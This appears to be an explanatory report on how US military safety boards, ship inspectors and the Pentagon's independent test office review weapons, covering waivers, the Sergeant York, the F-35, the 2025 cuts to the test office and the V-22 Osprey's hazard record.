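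The boards typically find whether a design complies with a particular safety standard. One such standard is that a munition should not arm until it is a safe distance from whoever fired it. At that distance, the chance that an explosion would hit the launching aircraft or ship, or send a dangerous fragment into a person, should be below 1 in 10,000. If a mission requires the munition to arm sooner, the program has to calculate the danger to the user and find an official willing to accept it.

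### A required review without a veto

The Navy's instruction for the board (the WSESRB), as Kratovil quotes it, bars a program from shipboard testing, aircraft testing or production approval "without an appropriate WSESRB review". The rule requires a review but not the board's approval. Kratovil writes that the board "does not have the authority" to impede the normal progress of an acquisition, and does not intend to. It makes recommendations to the program manager and to the official who decides whether the program may enter its next phase.

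*Explosives Safety*, a chapter from a Navy training manual, also describes the board as making recommendations to the project manager or the head of the relevant command. *Weapon System Explosive Safety Review Board (WSESRB)*, a web page by the Navy and Marine Corps Public Health Center, which is a member organization, refers to recommendations too. The board can therefore hold up a program that has not had its review, and perhaps one whose data are too poor to review, but it cannot hold up a program merely because its findings are unfavorable.

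A program manager who disagrees with a finding can change the design, send the board a written justification and ask it to close the finding, or make that case at another formal review. If the design still does not comply, the program must identify the resulting hazard, estimate the risk and consider ways to reduce it. It then seeks risk acceptance under MIL-STD-882E.

The weight of the board's objection depends on who can accept the risk. A program manager can accept a Medium risk, and so can settle a dispute with the board over one without anyone else's approval. Kratovil reports that in 1998 the manager could also accept Serious risks. Requiring an official one level higher to accept those risks strengthened the board's position without changing its powers.

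The board also has some influence over who must sign. When a program cannot eliminate a hazard, it assesses the risk and the board concurs, according to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity. A manager would presumably find it awkward to call a risk Medium over the board's written objection.

Public documents do not make clear how often programs have gone ahead against the board's advice. Kratovil gives the number of reviews, but not how many ended in nonconcurrence or what managers did next. The Navy could probably work this out from the board's transcripts and minutes. Without such a count, it is impossible to tell whether managers usually follow the advice because it is persuasive or whether the board avoids findings that managers would reject.

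More is known about a different set of waivers, which covered the rules on storing and handling explosives. The Navy had 180 of these waivers and exemptions in effect in 1995, and 114 by July 1998. Waivers lasted two years and exemptions lasted five. A senior commander had to certify that the operation was necessary, and a board of explosives specialists reviewed each renewal request. These controls were much tighter than NASA's controls on shuttle waivers before the Columbia accident. But the Navy's figures can't be used to count how many weapon designs entered service over the safety board's objections, because they cover places and procedures.

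### The Air Force and Army boards

The Air Force set up its munitions safety group in September 1965, three years before the Navy, after a disaster at an air base in Vietnam. Its system is now stronger than the Navy's. Under the Department of the Air Force's *Non-Nuclear Munitions Safety Board* (2023), a program generally needs the board's approval before it tests a munition on an Air Force or Space Force aircraft. No new munition may enter the inventory or operational use until the Air Force's Chief of Safety certifies it.

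The board has 14 voting members from different commands and agencies, and a chair who votes only to break a tie. Members try to agree unanimously, but any member in the minority can attach a written report to the minutes. The minutes then go to the acquisition and logistics staffs, which are counted as approving unless they object within 30 days. If a staff still disagrees after discussion, its written reasons go to the Chief of Safety along with the board's recommendation.

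The Air Force board does not have the final say either, because the Chief of Safety can reject its advice for or against certification. Unlike in the Navy, the deciding official works in safety, so a program manager whom the board rules against needs approval from someone with no delivery date to meet. The Chief of Safety can also withdraw certification from a munition already in service if its safety features prove inadequate. A certified weapon may still have known hazards, because other officials accept the risks that cannot be designed out.

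The Army divides the work among a fuze board, an ignition systems board and the board that has traditionally checked equipment before its release to units. For weapons that several services will use, the Department of Defense (2014) directs the separate boards to review them together and produce one set of findings. A program then doesn't have to meet different demands from three boards, but the systems that receive the findings give them different weight.

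### How the Navy inspects a new ship

The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey (INSURV) is much older than the explosives board. Congress established it in 1870 and put it into law in 1882, according to a history by INSURV. Its website says it reports directly to the Chief of Naval Operations and to the commander of U.S. Fleet Forces Command, which will have to operate many of the ships it inspects. This keeps the inspectors out of the shipbuilding programs' reporting line.

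The section of *Title 10* of the U.S. Code that governs the board does not let it refuse a new ship. The section requires naval officers to examine each ship at least once every three years if practicable, and to recommend which ships the Navy should remove from its register. Since 2020 the inspectors have had to give crews no more than minimal notice, except during trials before acceptance. The board's role in accepting ships comes from Navy policy, which the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations writes.

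For a new surface ship, the board runs acceptance trials at sea before the Navy takes delivery from the builder. It normally returns for final contract trials before the builder's guarantee runs out. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2017) sets out how the inspectors classify what they find:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starred | Significantly degrades an assigned mission, or keeps the crew from living aboard safely | A failure in a critical part of the propulsion system |
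| Part I | Likely to make the ship unseaworthy or substantially reduce its ability to carry out a mission | An anchor that the crew cannot retrieve |
| Part II | Less significant, but needs correction to meet specifications | Missing signs or damaged paint |
| Part III | Falls short of Navy standards but would cost too much to fix | A lifeboat compartment too small for the required lifeboat |

The builder or the Navy must correct a starred deficiency before delivery unless the Chief of Naval Operations waives it. Giving the chief this power is better than leaving it to the program manager, because the chief also answers for the fleet that will use the ship. But the chief may badly want the ship, and the same officer receives the board's warning, rules on the waiver and decides whether to accept the ship.

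### Ships accepted with serious deficiencies

The Navy accepted USS San Antonio, the first of a class of amphibious transport ships, in 2005 despite serious deficiencies. Testers initially found the class operationally unsuitable, meaning the Navy could not adequately support the ships in service, based on factors that included reliability and safety. The class passed after several retests, but by then seven of the ships had joined the fleet, according to GAO. When a shipyard builds a class continuously, problems left unsolved in the first ship can be repeated in the next several.

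The best numbers come from GAO's examination of eight ships in 2017. The auditors picked a mix of types, shipyards and early and late members of each class, so the results do not represent the whole Navy. Six of the ships had reached the fleet, often a year or more after delivery. These are the deficiencies still uncorrected on those six:

| Ship | Starred, at delivery | Starred, on joining the fleet | All classes, at delivery | All classes, on joining the fleet |
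|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somerset, amphibious transport | 0 | 0 | 970 | 31 |
| America, amphibious assault ship | 0 | 0 | 2,420 | 186 |
| Michael Murphy, destroyer | 4 | 0 | 1,286 | 4 |
| Fort Worth, littoral combat ship | 4 | 0 | 1,426 | 103 |
| Coronado, littoral combat ship | 4 | 2 | 780 | 183 |
| Mississippi, submarine | 22 | 1 | 293 | 253 |

Across all eight ships, the inspectors found 117 starred deficiencies before delivery. Builders and program offices corrected 12, and the Chief of Naval Operations waived the other 105. The board recommended accepting the ships anyway. Its officials told GAO that they had recommended against a delivery only once in 18 years.

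The inspectors may have judged, correctly, that most of these defects could wait, or they may have learned that the Navy would take the ship regardless and saved their objections for an extreme case. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but a board that finds 117 serious deficiencies and still endorses every delivery serves mainly to tell the Navy what to repair.

Most of the waivers went to two ships, each the first of its class. The destroyer Zumwalt had 32 starred deficiencies when the Navy took delivery in May 2016, and subtraction from GAO's totals gives 39 for the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford. Waivers had become part of the construction plan for both ships. The Navy had planned to accept Zumwalt's hull and machinery before activating its combat systems, and the ship arrived with a temporary navigation system, which by itself required a waiver. The carrier's program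 office expected only 2 of the ship's 11 weapons elevators to be installed by delivery in May 2017. The program's senior acquisition official had notified the Chief of Naval Operations before delivery that it would need a waiver.

Some defects were relatively minor. The one starred deficiency left on the submarine Mississippi was a missing mast, which it needed only for certain operations and which the fleet agreed to install. But one of the deficiencies left on Coronado involved a radar fault that could have launched countermeasures unintentionally. The program office did not fix it until nearly four months after the ship joined the fleet.

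The count of starred deficiencies also misses some problems. Somerset had none at delivery, but inspectors found leaking couplings during its acceptance trials in October 2013. The program replaced them in June 2015, after the board's last inspection, and handed the ship to the fleet a month later. The new couplings, which were supposed to last the life of the ship, soon failed. The fleet then paid about $600,000 every three months to replace them. Program officials blamed a manufacturing defect and said the builder had corrected it.

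This happened because the Navy did much of its repair work after the final contract trials. Navy policy called on the board to recommend whether a ship should join the fleet, but board officials said they made no such recommendation because they did not see the ship after the repairs.

### The case for waivers and the case against

A military organization sometimes needs equipment before it meets every rule. Besides the waiver for loading rockets, the Army forces aboard the Kitty Hawk in 2001 received one to bring ordnance without protection against heat, according to the Ordnance Safety & Security Activity. This was a serious concession on a carrier, since burning fuel had set off bombs aboard the Forrestal. But refusing the waiver might have kept those forces out of the opening weeks of a war. Safety precautions also interfered with operations. To keep stray radio energy from setting off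 the Army's ordnance, the ship had to restrict its transmissions, which weakened its communications and its ability to detect and track other craft.

Delaying a new ship's delivery also causes practical problems. The crew starts operating the ship around the time of delivery, so a long wait at the yard can leave hundreds of trained sailors with little to do while older ships cover the new ship's missions. All seven program offices in the 2017 study told GAO that delivering a ship with no deficiencies was unrealistic. They argued that some repairs cost too much or take too long to justify holding up delivery. Postponing some work until after delivery can also let the Navy install newer electronics instead of equipment that it would soon replace.

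Delivering a ship is also different from sending it on a mission. On the six ships that finished the process, uncorrected starred deficiencies fell from 34 to 3. *Government Watchdog Finds Defective Ships Will Enter Navy*, an article by POGO, a group that monitors government spending, also notes that the total for all classes of deficiency fell from 7,175 to 760. Most of the waived work was done, so it would be wrong to treat all 105 waivers as cases of the Navy sending sailors out in dangerous ships.

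The Navy loses leverage once it accepts a ship. GAO found in 2016 that the Navy paid to fix the vast majority of defects that were the builder's responsibility but were discovered after delivery. The fleet pays to fix any defects that remain when the ship joins it, and these add to a maintenance backlog from the ship's first day. Program offices judged quality by whether the builder had followed the contract. On the two littoral combat ships, they considered a communications system satisfactory because the builder had installed it to specification, but sailors found that it often failed and had no spare parts.

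Early acceptance also made programs look closer to schedule. The Navy's reports to Congress recorded delivery dates, and Zumwalt counted as delivered about five years before the Navy planned to deploy it. In December 2016 Congress changed the law so that a ship counts as delivered only when the Secretary of the Navy determines that it is complete and the Navy has custody of all its systems. The change removed one reason to want waivers but left the authority to grant them unchanged. The Navy then moved the reported delivery dates for Zumwalt and three other ships.

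The weakest part of the Navy's process is that it lacks a clear deadline for fixing deficiencies. Its policy called for ships free of deficiencies but did not specify which ones or by when. Officials responsible for the policy considered a ship free of a defect once someone had identified the defect and planned a repair. GAO (2013) had already recommended a clearer rule. The Navy revised the policy the next year without one, and the officials later said they had not known about the recommendation. If waivers had an expiry date, like those for explosives storage, the Navy could still accept a ship early, but someone would have to request another waiver if the repair was late.

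According to the follow-up record for GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding*, every ship that had final contract trials in fiscal year 2022 later had a special trial or retrial, which let inspectors check more of the repairs. But as of April 2025 the Navy had not updated its delivery policy, and it considered a full definition of a complete ship impractical. The inspection board disagreed and called the missing definition a key reason the fleet inherits defects.

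### What the public can find out

The Navy had restricted public access to the board's inspection reports, which made it harder for outsiders to see when a ship had done badly. Congress partly reversed this in 2018 by requiring an annual report on the fleet's condition that the Navy could release without redactions. The requirement was due to expire in October 2021, but Congress made it permanent that year and added a classified version and a briefing for lawmakers.

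The public reports have included unfavorable findings. In its letter accompanying INSURV (2020), the Navy acknowledged declining trends in two areas and promised Congress a follow-up within 60 days. INSURV (2022) reported that several types of new ship, including the Ford carriers, the Zumwalt destroyers and the Navy's current attack submarines, had departed significantly from the trial requirements or done worse on their trials. The letter with INSURV (2023) again described the report as fully releasable.

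The law requires a summary of the fleet's condition, the number and types of ships inspected, and five-year trends for ships in service. It does not require the Navy to list the starred deficiencies on each new ship, the waivers, or the reasons for them. A reader can therefore learn that a class of ships is doing poorly, but not what the Chief of Naval Operations knew when accepting a particular ship. GAO could count the 105 waivers because its auditors had access to the Navy's records. No comparable public audit has examined the explosives board's findings and what became of them.

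## The Pentagon's independent test office

The Navy's two boards belong to the service that is buying the weapon. In 1983 Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to get a more independent view. The director works in the Office of the Secretary of Defense and oversees realistic tests of every service's major weapons. A program cannot enter full-rate production, when the factory builds at its planned pace, until the director has reported to the Secretary and to Congress. But production can go ahead even if the report is entirely negative.

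### Why Congress wanted outside testers

In developmental tests, engineers check a weapon against its technical specifications, usually under controlled conditions. In operational tests, ordinary troops use it in the field under conditions meant to resemble combat. According to *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), the Pentagon official responsible for operational testing before 1983 reported to the under secretary in charge of developing the weapons. Testers often chose easy targets, and the Pentagon often lowered the standard when a weapon did badly.

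Senator David Pryor, who sponsored the new office, compared the old system to students writing, supervising and grading their own exam. In a hearing statement quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019), Senator William Roth blamed incentives, saying that contractors and Pentagon officials whose reputations depended on the program wanted to reach production quickly. Roth saw benefits in speed, as long as somebody independent checked what the weapon could do.

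Pentagon leaders and the defense industry fought the proposal, according to the Stimson Center essay *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, which strongly favors the office. Aviation Week's editorial "A Bad Idea for Testing" (1983) said Senate leaders had accepted the idea as a compromise while trying to save funding for the MX missile. Voteview records that the Senate approved it by 91 votes to 5, but if the editorial was right, that margin exaggerates how much senators liked the idea.

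### What the Sergeant York tests showed

The Sergeant York was an Army air-defense vehicle with two radar-directed guns, meant to protect troops near the front from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. Its problems were part of the argument for creating the new office, and it became the office's first big test.

The Army planned to buy 614 of the vehicles for about $4 billion and to have the first in service within six and a half years. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) explains that the Army tried to save time by scheduling less testing before production. The 1981 contract with Ford Aerospace gave the Army three yearly options to buy vehicles at fixed prices. Each option had a set deadline regardless of test results, so the Army risked losing a good price if it waited for better evidence.

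A check that began in November 1981 indicated that Ford had not fixed known deficiencies. GAO told Congress that the Army also canceled a seven-month reliability test because the prototypes were not fit for it. The Army still bought the first two batches, totaling 146 vehicles. In September 1984, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger put off further production until the Army had run more realistic tests. According to Time, Congress then approved more money on the condition that Weinberger certify that the gun met its contract specifications.

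The vehicle met 141 of the 163 specifications tested, though Army evaluators considered seven of the failures particularly significant. The operational tests ended in June 1985, in the fourth year of production, and were the first attempt to test the gun on a realistic battlefield. The Army concluded that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it was meant to replace. The new test director, Jack Krings, found it ineffective at air defense, unsuitable for combat because it was so often out of order, and only marginally better than what the Army already had.

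Weinberger accepted Krings's evaluation and canceled the program on August 27, 1985. By then the Army had received 64 vehicles, and the program had cost $1.8 billion, according to Time. It had saved the Army little time. The Army expected the first vehicles to be ready in March 1987, ten years after the program began, compared with an average of 12 years for seven other major Army weapons.

Weinberger stopped the Sergeant York, relying on an independent reading of the tests that contradicted the Army's. It helped that Congress had required him to vouch for the gun personally before the program could receive more money. The new limit on full-rate production did not stop the gun, because the Army had decided to produce it before that limit became law.

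### What the office judges and what it controls

The President appoints the director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The director is outside the chain of command of the people who develop and test the weapons. By law, the director's reports go straight to the Secretary and Congress, according to an archived DOT&E page, so the services cannot soften them first.

The office judges whether a weapon is effective, suitable and survivable. An effective weapon accomplishes its mission when typical troops use it. Suitability is about keeping the weapon working in the field. The Navy's San Antonio class at first failed this test, and the office found the V-22 Osprey unsuitable in 2000. Safety is only one of several factors in suitability, so an unsuitable weapon is not necessarily dangerous.

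The U.S. Code's *Major systems and munitions programs* requires realistic survivability tests, and a report on them, before a covered system can go beyond low-rate production. These tests assess how well the system and its crew withstand enemy fire. The Stimson Center's account of one test shows why realism matters. An Air Force officer, James Burton, had arranged to fire Soviet weapons at a Bradley armored vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition. The night before, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water, which would have made the Bradley look much safer than it was.

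The director also has the right to approve a major program's test plan, though not the weapon itself, and operational testing cannot begin without that approval. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) reports 620 approvals of test plans and related master plans in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, and only 14 refusals. Some programs later revised a rejected plan and got it approved, and one had sent in the wrong version.

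GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) studied 13 weapons and found that the office used this power to find problems that the services might have missed. For example, it required soldiers to carry the Javelin antitank missile a realistic distance before firing it. Some missiles then failed to leave the launch tube, and the Army redesigned a faulty part. The office also insisted that the Air Force try a large airdrop from C-17 transport planes before full-rate production, though the Air Force had thought this test could wait. The tests showed that turbulence behind planes flying in close formation could partly deflate or collapse parachutes, and by 1997 the Army still had not approved mass drops of troops that way.

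### Why the production bar is not a veto

Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major weapon may not go beyond low-rate initial production until its initial operational tests are complete. The test office's director must then report whether the tests were adequate and whether they confirmed that the weapon is effective and suitable. The Pentagon must wait for this report before expanding production, but the report meets the legal condition even if the director answers no to both questions.

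The law is weaker than it has often been described, as three decisions in GAO's 1997 study show. GAO's 1986 report on the Sergeant York summarized it as if the director had to confirm that the weapon worked. Time wrote that the services could not buy a new system in significant quantities without the office's approval.

| Weapon | What the office reported | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| M1A2 tank | Unsuitable, unreliable and unsafe | Full-rate production approved |
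| Joint STARS radar aircraft | Unsuitable as tested, with 18 of 71 performance criteria met | Full-rate production approved |
| C-17 transport plane | Immature software and unmet airdrop objectives | Full-rate production approved |

The M1A2 tank's turret moved without a command, its hot surfaces burned people who touched them, and its heavy machine gun sometimes fired by accident. The Army considered further operational tests unnecessary, but the office persuaded the Secretary to require them. When the Army retested the tank in 1995, the turret problem came back and the trial stopped. After more design changes, testers saw none of these faults in 1996. The office got the tank fixed about three years after the first tests, but it did not prevent full-rate production in the meantime.

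The office issues a required report of the kind described earlier. This report is stronger than the Navy explosives board's findings because the office has a say in what evidence is collected, and because Congress receives the office's conclusions and can cut funding. Testers inside the services told GAO that the office's support made it easier for them to take unpopular positions.

Still, legal independence does not guarantee a tough director. According to Time, a GAO study of six weapons found that the office was a failure in its early years. The Stimson Center says that attempts to weaken the office have included appointing directors who authorized compromised tests and inaccurate reports.

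### How the F-35 got around the limit

Low-rate production before the end of testing makes sense in principle, because testers need aircraft from the actual production line and a factory needs time to go from prototypes to full output. The law sets no firm limit on how many weapons a program can build this way, but the Pentagon must give Congress its reasons if the number exceeds 10 percent of the planned total.

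The F-35 fighter shows how far production can go under this rule before testing is finished. The Pentagon ordered the first two production aircraft in 2007. By the time formal operational testing began in December 2018, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had delivered more than 350. The last trials required a simulator of dense enemy air defenses, which was not ready until 2023. The test office reported in early 2024, and that March the Pentagon approved full-rate production, a decision it had planned for 2019.

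By then Lockheed Martin had delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft to the United States and its allies. American forces had about 630, roughly a quarter of the 2,456 they planned to buy; ten percent would have been about 245.

By 2021 the company was already delivering 142 F-35s a year, close to the planned full rate of about 156. If the Pentagon had refused to approve full-rate production in 2024, the factory could have carried on at much the same pace. A refusal would mainly have affected the program's reputation and the kinds of contract the Pentagon could use. The aircraft could also enter service without that approval, and the Marine Corps declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in 2015.

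Building early also made bad findings harder to act on. The test office counted 871 open deficiencies in 2020, according to the Stimson Center. Not all were serious, but fixing a defect in a fighter already in service may mean repairing hundreds of aircraft. By 2024, stopping production would also have disrupted suppliers, allied air forces and squadrons waiting to replace old aircraft. These were good reasons to continue, but they existed because the program had built so many F-35s before testing ended.

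A firm limit on the number of aircraft would have forced the decision much earlier. It might also have left the factory idle while the simulator was unfinished, so a sensible rule would need to allow exceptions. An official who had to sign for each extra batch would at least have had to defend each approval while stopping was still relatively cheap.

### Does independent testing slow programs down?

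Program managers have complained about the office almost since Congress created it. In 1993 a Pentagon advisory panel concluded that the office required unnecessary oversight and excessive detail. The department proposed cutting the office's powers the next year, but Congress declined. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing the office, but it survived. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, told colleagues during negotiations between the two chambers that the Senate had unanimously objected.

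The complaint has some basis. GAO's 1997 study found that the office consistently pushed for more testing before full-rate production, while the services wanted less and accepted more risk. Weapons that work also have to wait for their tests, so Asman was too optimistic in arguing that an independent office would delay only weapons that did not work.

Several studies suggest that independent testing usually adds little cost or delay. In 2011 the Pentagon's own acquisition chief commissioned an independent assessment of complaints about testing, which found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, costs or delays. The same year, the test office examined 78 programs and put the average extra cost of operational testing at about 1 percent of the total, though the office had an interest in a low figure. Even a small average cost can be hard for managers to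 cover, because most of it comes late in development, when little money is left.

GAO's 2015 study is the most useful. Its auditors asked military officials which programs had had significant disputes with the office during the previous five fiscal years. The officials named 42 out of 454. GAO then examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that the office had raised valid concerns in every one. Most of the ten had limited effects on cost or schedule, but three were expensive or threatened a long delay:

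- For the F-35, the office found in 2012 that the Pentagon's test ranges could not represent current electronic threats. Resolving the dispute added hundreds of millions of dollars in costs.
- For a new version of the Navy's main destroyer, the office wanted an unmanned ship to defend itself against missiles fired at close range, because the test was too dangerous with a crew aboard. The estimated cost was $320 million to $470 million, although the Navy might have recovered about $230 million by reusing the equipment.
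- For the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, the office wanted underwater explosions set off near the ship before its first deployment. This could have delayed deployment by one to six months. The Navy first proposed testing the next carrier instead, five to seven years later.

The Navy eventually ran the Ford's explosion tests in 2021, and the office reported that they had revealed ways to make the ship more survivable. The details are classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether the findings were worth the delay.

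None of these studies compared similar programs with and without independent oversight. Counting disputes misses programs that agreed to extra tests without a dispute, and officials complained to GAO about how long ordinary approvals could take. But the officials who chose the 42 cases had strong reason to mention their worst experiences. If the office routinely held up weapons for no good reason, they should have reported more than a handful of costly cases.

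Involving testers earlier could reduce the delays that do occur. GAO recommended this in a December 2025 report, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations. The Stimson Center objects to assigning the office's testers to program teams, because people who help develop a weapon gain a stake in its success. But a program could give testers early access to its designs and data without supervising them or asking them to share responsibility for the design.

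### The 2025 staff cuts

On May 27, 2025, Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink immediately. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

Before the 2025 reorganization order, the office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The order left 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. A defense official gave a lower starting count of 94 people, including military staff, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Even by that count, the office lost about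 half its staff. By January 2026, it had regained some civilian positions, for a total of 45, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

The order also ended contractor support within seven days. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to it for about two months. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who had ranked roughly equal to two-star generals when dealing with the military services. More junior staff took over those duties alongside their own work. A reviewer who has to tell a general that a test is inadequate may now find it harder to get the general to listen.

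The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some programs had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight, so the cuts to the office cannot explain the whole drop. The work removed from oversight included operational testing of the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*.

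Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging". Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) links Reed's criticism to concern about oversight of Golden Dome, the administration's planned missile defense system. The article offers no evidence that Hegseth made the cuts to protect Golden Dome from testing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defense officials said the cuts might speed up fielding but could sacrifice independent oversight.

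GAO's audit, released on June 30, 2026, gives the critics considerable support. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know well, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented problems. One gap in expertise was electronic warfare, the subject of the F-35 dispute. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a defect because of the cuts. Such a case would be hard to identify this early, since nobody documents the problems that a missing tester would have found.

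Some programs can also avoid the office's oversight by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster Pentagon process for developing and fielding new equipment. In February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 such programs, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand this work. Staff feared that the services could use the faster process to avoid required tests. GAO asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programs.

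### What Congress and the Pentagon did next

The order left the director's legal powers in place, and Congress responded mainly by trying to restore the office's resources. Its defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. A separate spending measure directed the office to explain within 60 days how the reorganization had affected testing. As of May 2026, the office had not delivered that report. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) did come out in March, signed by Carroll Quade, who was temporarily performing the director's duties.

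By the end of July, the Pentagon had removed all of the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded that it restore them in an August 12 letter published by Warren's office in the U.S. Senate (2026). They also urged Hegseth to reverse the staff cuts and asked him to explain, by August 26, what analysis had supported the cuts and whether the services or defense companies had helped choose which programs to drop.

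*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) covered the dispute at the end of the month. By law, if the annual report is classified or restricted, the director must also give Congress a version that is neither. Lawmakers should therefore still receive the findings, but taking down the public copies makes it harder for anyone else to learn that the Pentagon bought a weapon after its own testers reported that it did not work.

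## The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey is a tiltrotor, with a large rotor at each wingtip. The rotors point upward for takeoff and landing, as on a helicopter, and tilt forward so the aircraft can fly like an airplane. An Osprey crashed in April 2000, killing 19 Marines. The test office reported on the aircraft that November, and within a month another Osprey crashed and killed four more.

The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly versions of the Osprey. A joint program office manages the aircraft for all three services. It is part of the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which buys and supports the Navy's aircraft. The program office keeps the list of the Osprey's hazards and oversees efforts to fix them. At least three fatal crashes have involved hazards that were already on the list.

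### The tests that the program cut

A helicopter that descends quickly with little forward speed can sink into air its own rotor has disturbed and lose lift. Pilots call this vortex ring state, and in an ordinary helicopter it often ends in a hard landing. The Osprey's two rotors are far apart, so one can lose lift while the other keeps it. The aircraft then rolls over, and near the ground the pilot has no time to recover.

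The program's safety staff had recorded part of this danger in 1995. They rated a loss of lift 1D, meaning potentially catastrophic but remote, according to the Panel to Review the V-22 Program, which the Secretary of Defense appointed after the second crash. They did not mention a roll, and the only control they listed was "Training". But the draft flight manual had the relevant warning under the wrong heading, and the simulator could not reproduce the loss of control.

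Flight tests might have filled the gap. The original plan for testing how the aircraft handled, including in vortex ring state, had 103 test conditions, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2001). The program cut these to 49 to save money and time, and pilots flew only 33. The 16 they skipped were for a heavily loaded aircraft at 0, 40 and 80 knots. NAVAIR checked that pilots could safely follow the manual's warning not to descend faster than 800 feet per minute at speeds below 40 knots, but it did not explore what would happen if a pilot far exceeded that limit.

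The Osprey then entered operational testing with many known faults. The program asked for 21 waivers, including one because the aircraft could not yet fly in icing conditions. The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey listed 40 open deficiencies in its more serious categories, including excessive lightning currents on the internal fuel lines. The board still recommended going ahead, provided that the Chief of Naval Operations' staff approved a plan to resolve them.

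One night that April, two Ospreys were approaching an Arizona airfield as part of these tests. The second was flying at about 40 knots and descending at more than 2,000 feet per minute when it rolled over and hit the ground, killing everyone aboard. The pilot had far exceeded the manual's limit, but the panel doubted that the crews clearly understood the danger. NAVAIR ordered thorough tests only after the crash. In those tests, pilots entered vortex ring state seven times and found that the Osprey gave less warning than most helicopters. The skipped tests would have covered the speed at which the aircraft crashed, though nobody can be sure they would have revealed the roll.

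### The test office's finding and a second crash

The test office judged the Osprey effective but "not operationally suitable", mainly because it broke down too often and took too much work to maintain. In tests it averaged 0.6 flight hours between failures, against a requirement of 1.4. An August 2000 audit by the Department of Defense's inspector general had also found 22 deficiencies that the program would not correct and test before the full-rate production decision due that December.

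The Marine Corps disputed the office's finding. At a press conference recorded in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), Brigadier General James Amos said the Navy's testers had used the same numbers and found the aircraft suitable. Asked about vortex ring state, Amos said a pilot would never enter it while flying within the established limits. The Marine Corps was still relying on training, as it had in 1995, although 19 people had died in an aircraft whose pilot had exceeded those limits.

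Amos also said that 73 percent of the aircraft in the training squadron were ready to fly, up from 57 percent during the tests. The panel later noted that the inspector general was investigating allegations that readiness information in that squadron had been falsified. The 73 percent figure may have been accurate, but it was weak evidence against an independent test report.

On December 5, two days before the planned production decision, the Navy official responsible asked for more data and postponed the decision until later in the month, according to another Department of Defense briefing. On December 11 an Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing all four Marines aboard. A hydraulic line had failed after rubbing against a wire bundle. The pilot repeatedly reset the flight controls, which set off a software fault, and the crew lost control. A similar line had failed on another Osprey in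 February. That pilot landed before having time to reset the controls, so the software fault stayed hidden. Mechanics replaced the line, and the aircraft returned to flying.

DOT&E later wrote that the Navy had delayed the production decision because of the office's findings. That account seems fair, but the delay was meant to last only weeks. It took the second crash to ground the aircraft and bring in the panel. The panel agreed with the test office that the Osprey was too unreliable for operational units, but found no fundamental flaw in the tiltrotor concept. It advised the Pentagon to cut production to the minimum that would keep the factory going and spend the savings on maturing the design.

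The restructured program took almost five years to earn approval. In September 2005 the test office found the Osprey effective and suitable, and the Pentagon's acquisition chief approved full-rate production, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*. The Navy had been responsible for the production decision in 2000.

### How a hazard gets on the list and off it

A risk assessment can start with an accident, an engineering study or a squadron's report. Safety engineers rate the hazard with the matrix described earlier. The program then looks for a remedy, such as a new part or a different flight procedure, before an official accepts any remaining risk. In 2001 a working group chaired by one of the program office's engineers closed records when the program decided that no further action was warranted, which means a closed record can describe a hazard that still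 exists.

Diana Moldafsky, a GAO director, explained the current categories to Congress. By June 2025 the office had 79 assessments dating from 2010 or later, which Moldafsky (2026), in *Osprey Aircraft*, divided as follows:

| Status | Assessments | What the program has done |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 19 | Identified the risk, but not yet analyzed it or responded with a remedy |
| Monitor | 15 | Identified the risk and is watching for trends before choosing a response |
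| Closed | 45 | Completed its remedies and accepted the remaining risk |

So 34 of the 79 were open or only monitored. Six were general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the program had accepted for the life of the aircraft. The other 28 were specific to the Osprey and had a median age of about nine years. GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) adds that 17 of them had been unresolved for 6 to 14 years.

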